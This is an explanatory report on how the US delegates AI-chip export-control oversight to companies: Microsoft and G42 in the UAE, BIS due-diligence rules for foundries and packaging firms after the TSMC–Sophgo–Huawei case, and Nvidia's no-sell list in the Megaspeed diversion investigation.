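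In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The announcement also described a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement on security, trade compliance and responsible use of AI, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft did not publish the text, so outsiders know its terms only from the parties' own statements.

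In an interview with Reuters the following month, Smith said G42 had agreed to check who was using Microsoft's technology and to keep Chinese companies from training models with it. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without depending on the Emirati courts. Smith also expected the most sensitive chips and models to need a sealed area inside the data centre, with its own entry restrictions.

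The first chip licences made Microsoft responsible for controlling access. In December 2024, Axios reported that the US government had approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to keep out people working for organisations headquartered in China and anyone on the Entity List. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, licences for the Middle East generally prohibited physical and remote access by companies from arms-embargoed countries.

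The Microsoft–G42 arrangement created two layers of punishment. BIS can fine Microsoft for breaching a licence, and Microsoft can pursue G42 under their contract. BIS has strong leverage over Microsoft, whose business depends on American law. Microsoft also has strong leverage over G42 because it can withdraw its cloud services, but it has to choose to do so. A Microsoft employee who reported a serious breach by G42 would be reporting a company that Microsoft partly owns, and might trigger an investigation of Microsoft as well.

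It is unclear who would look for a breach if Microsoft didn't. In its announcement, Microsoft named no outside auditor and did not promise public reports. The two governments may have inspection rights under the unpublished text, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but outsiders cannot tell how often anyone checks or what happens to the results.

Microsoft later published figures for the chips. In November 2025 it said that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that licences granted that September allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, which it did not say, the total is

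(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 ≈ 409 million,

or about 26,000 H100s. That is large enough to train a serious model, though well short of the biggest American clusters.

### From Microsoft's licences to a list of approved companies

The United States and the UAE had already agreed on much larger plans in May 2025. Their framework for technology cooperation included a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt would run about 1.4 million H100 chips at 700 watts each, ignoring cooling and other equipment. G42 was to build the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first gigawatt. The Commerce Department stressed at the time that American companies would run the data centres.

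In November 2025, Commerce also authorised G42, the company Microsoft had been supposed to supervise, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in its own name. The authorisation was subject to security and reporting requirements that Commerce did not publish in full.

BIS turned this case-by-case approval into a standing list in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a seller still needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list. The list has three groups:

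- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception for trusted recipients, also lets the American companies and the government agencies receive many other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre, while G42 and Core42 can receive only the chips.

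Other companies can ask to join the list of approved operators. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which had seats on the VEU committee, have no stated role. BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but the process has no equivalent of the VEU programme's long list of disclosures. The operator list also leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, so it does not tie their approval to an inspected data centre.

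The published rule sets no security standard for the chips and does not require approved companies to report on their tenants. Those companies may have accepted such conditions privately, and the ordinary restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. But the government now relies mainly on who the company is, and much less on public commitments about how it will run a particular site.

G42's entry shows how much nationality matters. Its approval expires unless it becomes a US company by the deadline, BIS issues a further notice, or it reapplies successfully. The rule does not define a US company, so G42 might be able to satisfy the requirement by moving its headquarters to the US on paper. That would make G42 easier to sue in American courts but would not necessarily change who controls it.

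The seller has to make the first check. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise exporters to confirm that the recipient and every end user, not just the purchaser, appear on the list. Finding out whether an unlisted company will really control the machines is much harder than looking up a name, particularly when the buyer and the operator belong to the same corporate group.

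### The case for and against relying on a large operator

Smith argued that the G42 arrangement would bring American rules along with American technology. If the United States refused to sell, the UAE could buy from Chinese suppliers, and Washington would have no say over what happened in those data centres. A company that operates as widely as Microsoft can apply the same procedures in dozens of countries where BIS has no staff.

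Heim made a more administrative argument on the ChinaTalk podcast. He thought the officials who designed universal approval knew BIS was short of money and had trouble handling licences, and wanted to concentrate on the biggest data centres. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said on the same programme that BIS could hardly check every data centre when it did not know where they all were. Approval helps with this because operators have to identify themselves to get it.

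BIS estimated that the July 2026 rule would spare companies only about 50 licence applications a year, or 25 hours of form filling. But a single application can cover a very large sale, and waiting for an answer burdens an operator far more than filling in the form. Companies mostly gain speed and certainty, while BIS gives up the chance to examine each sale.

Large operators also have security staff that few governments could match, but that doesn't make them reliable. In the same month that Microsoft announced its investment in G42, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate, and Microsoft promised to reform. The episode weakens the case for trusting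 a company with the most sensitive chips because of its reputation.

Microsoft could lose licences, government contracts and political goodwill after a serious leak, and together these are worth far more than its stake in G42. This risk is probably the best argument for the arrangement, but the argument works only if Microsoft expects the government to find out and act. The US government depends heavily on Microsoft's software, so a threat to cut the company off is hard to believe, though a large fine is more plausible.

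In July 2024, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership moved on to advanced chips and models. They were concerned about G42 itself and about the process, because a private company had negotiated terms of national importance that Congress had not seen. Publishing the agreement, with site plans and other sensitive details removed, would address much of the concern about process, but Microsoft would still be earning money from the customer it was monitoring.

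Relying on Microsoft alone was another weakness, which the July 2026 list reduced by naming seven other American companies. BIS could more credibly threaten to remove a company it had lost confidence in, because another could supply the same customers. But several of the companies compete for the same Emirati contracts, which discourages them from asking a customer awkward questions about its owners.

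### The end of the validated programme

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme from the regulations, along with its universal and national versions. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that the rule had never been enforced. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the VEU programme among the parts removed.

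The November rule also continued an existing licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for preapproved entities. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the requirement as new, but the official summary lists five other countries and not the UAE, and the July text in the Federal Register shows that both the requirement and the exception were already in force. They were new only in a technical sense. In July, BIS had named the UAE in the requirement for a less powerful class of AI chips. For the most powerful class, it had relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the regulations and which BIS said it would keep enforcing for the UAE. Once the worldwide requirement was gone, BIS needed a separate one to keep the same control.

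The UAE's approved companies therefore kept their privileges when the validated programme ended. Operators elsewhere could no longer earn universal or national approval by opening their sites to inspection. BIS will have to decide what to do about G42 if it has not become an American company by 6 April 2027.

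## Chip factories and packaging firms asked to vouch for chip designs

Foundries are factories that make chips designed by other companies. US export rules depend on how powerful a chip is, which the designer knows far better than the foundry does. A dishonest designer could understate the chip's performance and have a controlled AI chip made without a licence.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

Huawei was already on the Entity List in 2024, so TSMC needed a licence to make advanced chips for it. That autumn the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC. The silicon matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

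TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China AI-suitable chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer, and in January 2025 Sophgo joined Huawei on the Entity List. A 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes the orders as potentially covering millions of chips. In October 2025 TechInsights again found TSMC components, this time in Huawei's newer 910C, as the House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Secretary that December.

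The same Reuters report, also carried by Claims Journal (2025), said in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. Because BIS can fine a company at most twice the value of the transactions, a fine that large would imply sales of at least $500 million. In its letter, the House committee praised the department for holding TSMC accountable, but neither side appears to have announced a fine by early December 2026. The recent large settlements that BIS's head listed for Congress in July 2026 did not include one with TSMC.

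### Why the older guidance was not enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to the Sophgo case in January 2025 with a rule for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. Foundries had too little guidance, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Since October 2023, BIS had told them to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. But a chip with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and the guidance did not cover such chips.

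Packaging made evasion easier. A foundry makes dies, which are bare pieces of silicon, and a packaging firm then mounts one or more of them in a finished chip. A customer could order dies with 45 billion transistors each, just under the warning level, and pay another company to put two in one package, which the foundry might never see.

The foundry could not always protect itself by studying the design, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential files. BIS also accepted that engineers would find it hard to judge a chip's performance from those files. It therefore settled on two things that companies could check, the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

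### A presumption against the customer

The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if they are made on a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or have transistors that are not flat. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export or transfer such a chip must presume that it belongs to the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, and that it is for data centres.

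A chip really belongs to that class if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also belongs if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the dies in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Many ordinary phone and laptop processors come from the same advanced factories and are not controlled AI chips, so BIS gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet, or another attestation, showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are too low for the controlled class.
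- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, and attests that the finished chip has few enough transistors.
- A packaging firm approved by BIS makes the same attestation about transistors.

Both packaging attestations require the finished chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text sets no separate limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. A promise from the customer or end user is enough only if it fits one of these routes.

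Companies can estimate a chip's transistor count without opening the design file. They multiply the area of each advanced die in the package by the maximum number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then add the results. The estimate may be much too high, but if it is below the limit, the true count must be too. In close cases, they can run standard software on the layout file to get a better count.

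### Who can give an attestation

BIS named 33 approved designers in the rule. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent, but the list also includes Taiwan's MediaTek and Germany's Infineon. The agencies considered each company's record on export controls, its ownership and headquarters, and its history of buying advanced chips.

Other designers can apply to the same committee that decided on validated data centres. They have to describe their owners, their expected chips and their record keeping, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Companies from restricted countries cannot apply, because BIS thought they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

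An authorised designer, by contrast, needed no prior government vetting at first. It had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, have no parent in a restricted country, and agree to give information to the foundry for BIS. This let most existing business continue while the government learned who the customers were. As BIS wrote the rule, after 13 April 2026 a designer would also have to apply for approval, and it would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying.

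Every quarter, the foundry sends BIS a report on its authorised designers, listing the products and quantities sold, with a know-your-customer form for each designer. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, including whether the company lacks a website, whether its senior managers overlap with those of a listed organisation, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination, and whether the customer is paying more than the market price. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead.

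BIS said it put this work on foundries because few companies can make advanced chips, and those few deal with many designers and packaging firms. It estimated that the new requests and reports would involve 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but not to find out who is behind a convincing shell company.

TSMC was one of the 24 approved packaging firms, although Commerce had ordered it to halt shipments to China two months earlier. Its inclusion makes some sense because TSMC packages many of the chips it makes and can count the dies it puts in them. Its trouble with Sophgo concerned the customer's identity, which a transistor count would not have revealed.

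### One chip, step by step

Suppose a company in Singapore designs a network switch chip with a TPP of 900 and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan in 2026, before the November changes. Because the foundry's process is newer than the 16/14-nanometre generation, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data centre chip.

The designer's datasheet shows that the presumption is wrong, but the foundry cannot rely on it. The company is not on the approved list, and Singapore is not in either of the country groups whose designers can be authorised. The foundry therefore has to look at the packaging. If it packages the chip itself in Taiwan, and the chip has one die of 180 square millimetres on a process that fits 140 million transistors into each square millimetre, the estimate is

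180 × 140 million ≈ 25 billion transistors.

This is below 30 billion, so the foundry can attest to it and ship the chip without a licence if no other restriction applies.

A die of 230 square millimetres would have an estimated count of about 32 billion transistors. The foundry could then check the layout file, and if the true count was 28 billion, the attestation would still work. Two of the smaller dies in one package would total about 50 billion and fail. A single small die would also fail if the customer sent it to an unapproved packaging firm, even though the silicon was unchanged.

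The transistor limit is a rough substitute for performance. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800. If a smaller chip got as much performance from each transistor, 30 billion of them would give

15,800 × 30/80 ≈ 5,900,

which is well above 4,800. Real chips do not scale this neatly, and BIS considered an advanced AI chip below the limit very unlikely. But a designer who set out to stay under 30 billion transistors might still be able to make a controlled chip. On a natural reading of the rule, a licence would still be required for that chip, because the attestation removes the presumption without changing the chip's real performance.

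### What a foundry takes on trust

| Fact | How the foundry can learn it |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Directly, because it runs the process |
| Area of each die | Directly |
| Maximum number of transistors | By calculation from the area and the process |
| Dies and memory in the finished chip | Directly if it does the packaging, otherwise from the packaging firm |
| TPP | Mostly from the designer |
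| Original developer of the design | From the customer and background checks |
| Final user | From the customer and background checks |

A foundry can verify physical facts about a chip more easily than the facts that mattered most in the Sophgo case. As Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out, a foundry cannot tell from a design who first developed it. It can notice that a small company has placed an implausibly large order, and the form includes a question about this, but the foundry would be investigating its own paying customer.

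The packaging firms have a similar conflict of interest. The government decides which firms are on the list, but the designer usually chooses one of them and pays it. A firm that gave false attestations could lose its place on the list and, with it, much of its advanced business. That threat is a good deterrent if somebody checks the finished chips. In the Huawei case, it was a private laboratory that found the TSMC die.

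The Applied Materials settlement suggests what a foundry could lose. The company sent chipmaking machines worth about $126 million through South Korea to SMIC, a listed Chinese chipmaker, and argued that the US rules did not apply because final assembly took place in Korea. BIS rejected the argument and imposed the maximum fine, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026). BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that the company pays and completes its audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

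Applied Materials knew who its customer was, whereas a foundry may have been deceived. The foundry could still face a civil fine, but following the January 2025 rule would give it a much better defence than just taking the customer's word. BIS has also settled for far less than the maximum fine. Seagate shipped Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of disk drives, and in 2023 it paid $300 million, about 27% of their value, to settle. An export ban on TSMC is hard to imagine, since it would cut off the factory that makes Nvidia's chips.

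### The November 2026 changes

Foundries soon had reason to doubt what the rule required. The presumption determined only what kind of chip a foundry was shipping, while the need for a licence also depended partly on the chip's destination. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which went unenforced from May 2025, and older controls covered only certain groups of countries. A foundry could therefore presume that a chip was controlled and still conclude that it could ship the chip without a licence to an unvetted designer in a country outside those groups.

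In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the rule was still in effect. He was concerned that foundries such as TSMC might think they could export unpackaged advanced dies to designers without approval. Commerce does not seem to have treated tightening the rules as urgent. The Senate Banking Committee's letter cites a June report in Politico Pro that the department had dropped stricter guidance for chipmakers.

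BIS closed the gap on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access through overseas data centres. Shipping a controlled advanced chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised now requires a licence, whatever the destination, according to The National Law Review (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that foundries outside the United States must also look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

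BIS also withdrew the two packaging attestations for designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, certain countries. These are the countries that the US restricts over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A foundry therefore has to check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters. Designers in this group generally have to be approved or authorised themselves.

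The Singaporean network chip still has 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 900, but the foundry can no longer use its own count to show that the chip is harmless. Unless BIS approves the designer, the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled and get a licence. Israeli designers of advanced AI chips have a similar problem. Holland & Knight notes that they cannot qualify as authorised because Israel is outside the eligible country groups. The firm expects immediate disruption for any designers that BIS has not already approved.

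Trusting the customer's description failed, and the January 2025 rule was a response to that, but delegation as a whole did not clearly fail. No false packaging attestation appears to have come to light, and for 18 of the 22 months before BIS narrowed the attestations, foundries could reasonably doubt how much of the rule applied. BIS seems to have decided that it wanted to know who the chip designers in riskier countries were, however few transistors their chips had.

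BIS took some authority back from the packagers in under two years, whereas the credit rating agencies Kruck studied had held theirs for decades. The packagers also had little reason to resist, because they could keep packaging the same chips under a licence. TSMC is in a stronger position because BIS can change which customers need approval but still needs TSMC to screen them, report on them and refuse their orders.

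The change also means that once BIS approves a designer, the foundry can accept its datasheet and nobody has to count the transistors. For designers in the affected countries, BIS has therefore replaced a rough physical check on each chip with an occasional government check on the company. This works better against shell companies like the one described in the Senate letter, provided that the committee investigates applicants properly, but it doesn't help if an honest company wins approval and later starts to lie about its chips.

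## Nvidia's checks on its customers and the Megaspeed case

Nvidia keeps a private "no sell" list of customers it refuses to supply, and those customers have few good alternatives. The best-known name on the list is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In 2024 the US government began investigating whether some of those chips had gone to China.

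No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and prosecutors had not announced any charges against it by early December 2026. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export rules, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Some of the evidence below comes from official statements and sworn public testimony. The rest is less certain because it comes from politicians' accounts of closed interviews or from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

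### The investigation and the no-sell listing

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published an official chronology in November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted semiconductors. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

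Investigators needed information on indirect sales because Nvidia's chips usually reach a data centre inside a server built and sold by another company. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) predicts that suppliers will respond to such requests by demanding more paperwork, and faster, from distributors and resellers. It also warns that a supplier can cut off a customer before any government does.

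The joint statement does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), gave a reason at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, he said that servers often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments, and Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the list.

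On this account the check worked, since Nvidia gave up a very large customer without waiting for proof. But it did so only a month after federal investigators asked for its sales records. Nvidia may have acted because of what its own staff found or because the government was watching, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

A no-sell list is company policy, the weakest of the legal forms that delegated oversight can take. It differs from the government's Entity List in several ways:

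| | Nvidia's no-sell list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nvidia | A committee of officials, chaired by Commerce |
| Grounds | Whatever Nvidia thinks sufficient | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is a risk |
| Who has to follow it | Nvidia, and its partners if their contracts say so | Anyone dealing in goods covered by US export rules |
| Publicity | Nvidia can keep it private | The government publishes every name |
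| Penalty for ignoring it | Up to Nvidia | Fines, prison or loss of export privileges |

Nvidia can add a name to a private list more quickly because it does not have to persuade four or five government departments first. But other sellers may not know that Nvidia has cut a customer off, and they have no legal duty to do the same.

### What a site visit can show

A visitor to a data centre can check that the building exists, that it has enough power and cooling for the machines its owner ordered, and that the machines are there and running. With a list of serial numbers, the visitor can also check that they are the ones the supplier sold. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of fraud, in which there is no data centre at the address given.

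An inspector doesn't have to see every machine. Suppose a supplier's records show that a buyer received 1,000 servers, and 100 of them have gone. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. Each has a 90% chance of being present, so the chance of finding all 30 is about

0.9^30 ≈ 4%.

The inspector would discover the problem about 96% of the time after checking 3% of the servers, but only if the inspector chooses which ones to check. If the buyer picks the 900 servers to show, the inspector could examine all of them and learn nothing about the other 100.

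The blocked inspections mattered because once Megaspeed had refused access to some of the boxes, Nvidia could no longer draw conclusions about all the chips from the ones it had seen. The refusals don't prove that Megaspeed had diverted anything, since a cloud company might have an honest reason to keep a supplier away from its stock, such as a promise of confidentiality to a customer.

Even a complete count is accurate only on the day of the visit, since the owner can move the machines the following week. A count also shows little about remote access, and an operator has no obvious reason to show its customer records to a supplier that also sells to its competitors.

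### Assurances and reported shipments after June 2025

In August 2025, two months after the no-sell listing, Teter contacted the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed, who had declined a meeting. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak to them, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), citing *New York Times* reporting. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce officials deny that their superiors interfered in the case or told investigators to share information with Nvidia, according to 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026).

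A supplier may have a good reason to talk to investigators, such as learning whether a customer is dangerous or offering useful evidence. But the agents were also looking into Nvidia's own sales, and a company in that position also has an interest in finding out how much the agents know.

The case became public in October 2025, when a press investigation alleged that Megaspeed had helped move around $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dated 13 October, Senator Tom Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Ownership matters legally because a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters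 in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore.

Nvidia responded that month by saying its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found an ordinary small cloud business. In November 2025, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether such statements had been true. Huang replied that, based on the investigations it had done at the time, Nvidia did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

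Both statements may have accurately described what Nvidia's inspectors saw. But by then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed because, according to Huang, Megaspeed did not want it to see everything. An investor or official who read the public assurances would not have known this. Nvidia could have been more informative by saying how many chips Megaspeed had received, how many of them its inspectors had found, and which ones they had not been allowed to inspect.

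In the most serious allegation against Nvidia, the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, which would be until about February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's account of that report, the shipments are believed to have included H200s and newer Blackwell chips, to have come from Nvidia directly or through other companies, and to have gone on to China. Nvidia says Commerce had given it permission to ship.

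It is unclear what form that permission took. BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for AI chip exports to Malaysia during those months, so Nvidia might not have needed Commerce's approval unless it knew of a problem with the buyer. An official's informal assurance would protect Nvidia less than a licence, though Commerce would find it awkward to blame the company afterwards. If Commerce did approve the shipments, the more important failure may have been the government's.

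Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the no-sell listing covered Speedmatrix and another affiliate, PT Megaspeed International. RedState noted in mid-November that Commerce had not answered. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which is suspended, was meant to close the same kind of gap in the Entity List. Jensen Huang told House committees that he could not recall whether Megaspeed had any subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026.

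### The argument over Commerce's delay

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had added the company to its own list and 13 months after Cotton's letter. BIS also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix. A Commerce official said all seven were linked to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS will refuse licences to supply them by default. Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

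BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim to have proved any diversion. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to defend itself.

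The timing caused an argument within the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen". In a letter described by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated national security warnings. After the listing, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still had to explain why it had taken so long.

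Commerce could not easily say that it had been waiting for proof, because the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk, according to the Federal Register. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury makes the decision and can add a company by majority vote, according to another rule in the Federal Register. RedState reports that Bessent said four agencies favoured the listing. If he meant the other four members of the committee, they could have outvoted Commerce. In that case, either the committee never held a formal vote, or its chair had more control over the result than the voting rule suggests.

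The Justice Department's request that Commerce pause its inquiry may have contributed to the delay, although secrecy would have been a poor reason to wait, since Megaspeed had known about the investigation since agents interviewed its chief executive. Foreign policy probably also played a part. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. Commerce added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026.

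According to RedState, Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had offered limited cooperation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American export controls.

Commerce's delay supports part of Nvidia's defence. For 17 months after the no-sell listing, an exporter checking the government's list would not have found Megaspeed on it, even though the government had sent agents to Megaspeed's offices. During that time, the only publicly known formal restriction aimed at Megaspeed was one Nvidia had imposed on itself.

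### Who was in charge of compliance

Four leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath on 1 December 2026, and Teter the next day. Huang said Teter ran Nvidia's export compliance and handled its customer checks and dealings with government agencies, according to the Republican summary quoted in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Teter told the lawmakers he was not in charge of compliance. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge", according to the Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026).

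These accounts come mostly from legislators who had already criticised Nvidia, and "in charge" can mean several things. A general counsel might make the final decision on a difficult customer without managing the staff who do the daily checks. But someone has to be responsible for telling the sales teams, the server makers and the people handling orders from affiliates about a decision to stop selling. If the chief executive and the general counsel each thought this was someone else's job, those people might not have been told, even if nobody intended that.

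The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists what Huang said he did not know or could not recall about Megaspeed, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to the company, how much revenue those sales brought in, what checks Nvidia had done and why it had stopped selling. At the Senate hearing, he said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not remember when he had heard about the no-sell listing. He said he had learned the details behind Teter's decision only that week.

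Teter apparently knew much more. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter gave detailed answers in many cases about Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", a phrase close to the legal test for knowledge. A poor memory does not meet that test, but American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so what Teter and his colleagues knew may matter more than what Huang can remember.

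Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest. He has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang while she was an executive at Megaspeed, and he told the Senate that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. Some American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved this, China denies it, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe it. Even if the suspicion is false, the head of the company checking Megaspeed had a personal reason to want it treated well.

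Teter testified that he had not known about the relationship when he contacted the government about Megaspeed. When the committee asked whether Huang had wanted him to do so as a favour to her, he said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This shows why a company should require executives to disclose such relationships, though it is not evidence that Huang asked for a favour. If Teter had known about the relationship, he could have handed the matter to someone who did not report to Huang, such as an outside lawyer or a board member.

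His testimony also showed how closely Nvidia was involved in writing the rules. In December 2025 the administration had decided to allow sales to China of the H200, an improved version of the H100. Commerce showed Nvidia the conditions it planned to impose. According to the committee's summary, Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the Chinese companies sent back edits. Teter joined a call with US agencies to explain their position.

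Governments often consult the companies they regulate, and Nvidia's customers would know which conditions were practical. But the conditions were supposed to restrain those same customers. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the intermediary was passing the targets' wishes to the regulator, which is one of the routes to capture they describe. This would have been less worrying if Commerce had asked for public comments, as it often does with export rules, so that others could see what the buyers wanted and argue against it.

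### Whether Nvidia could have done more

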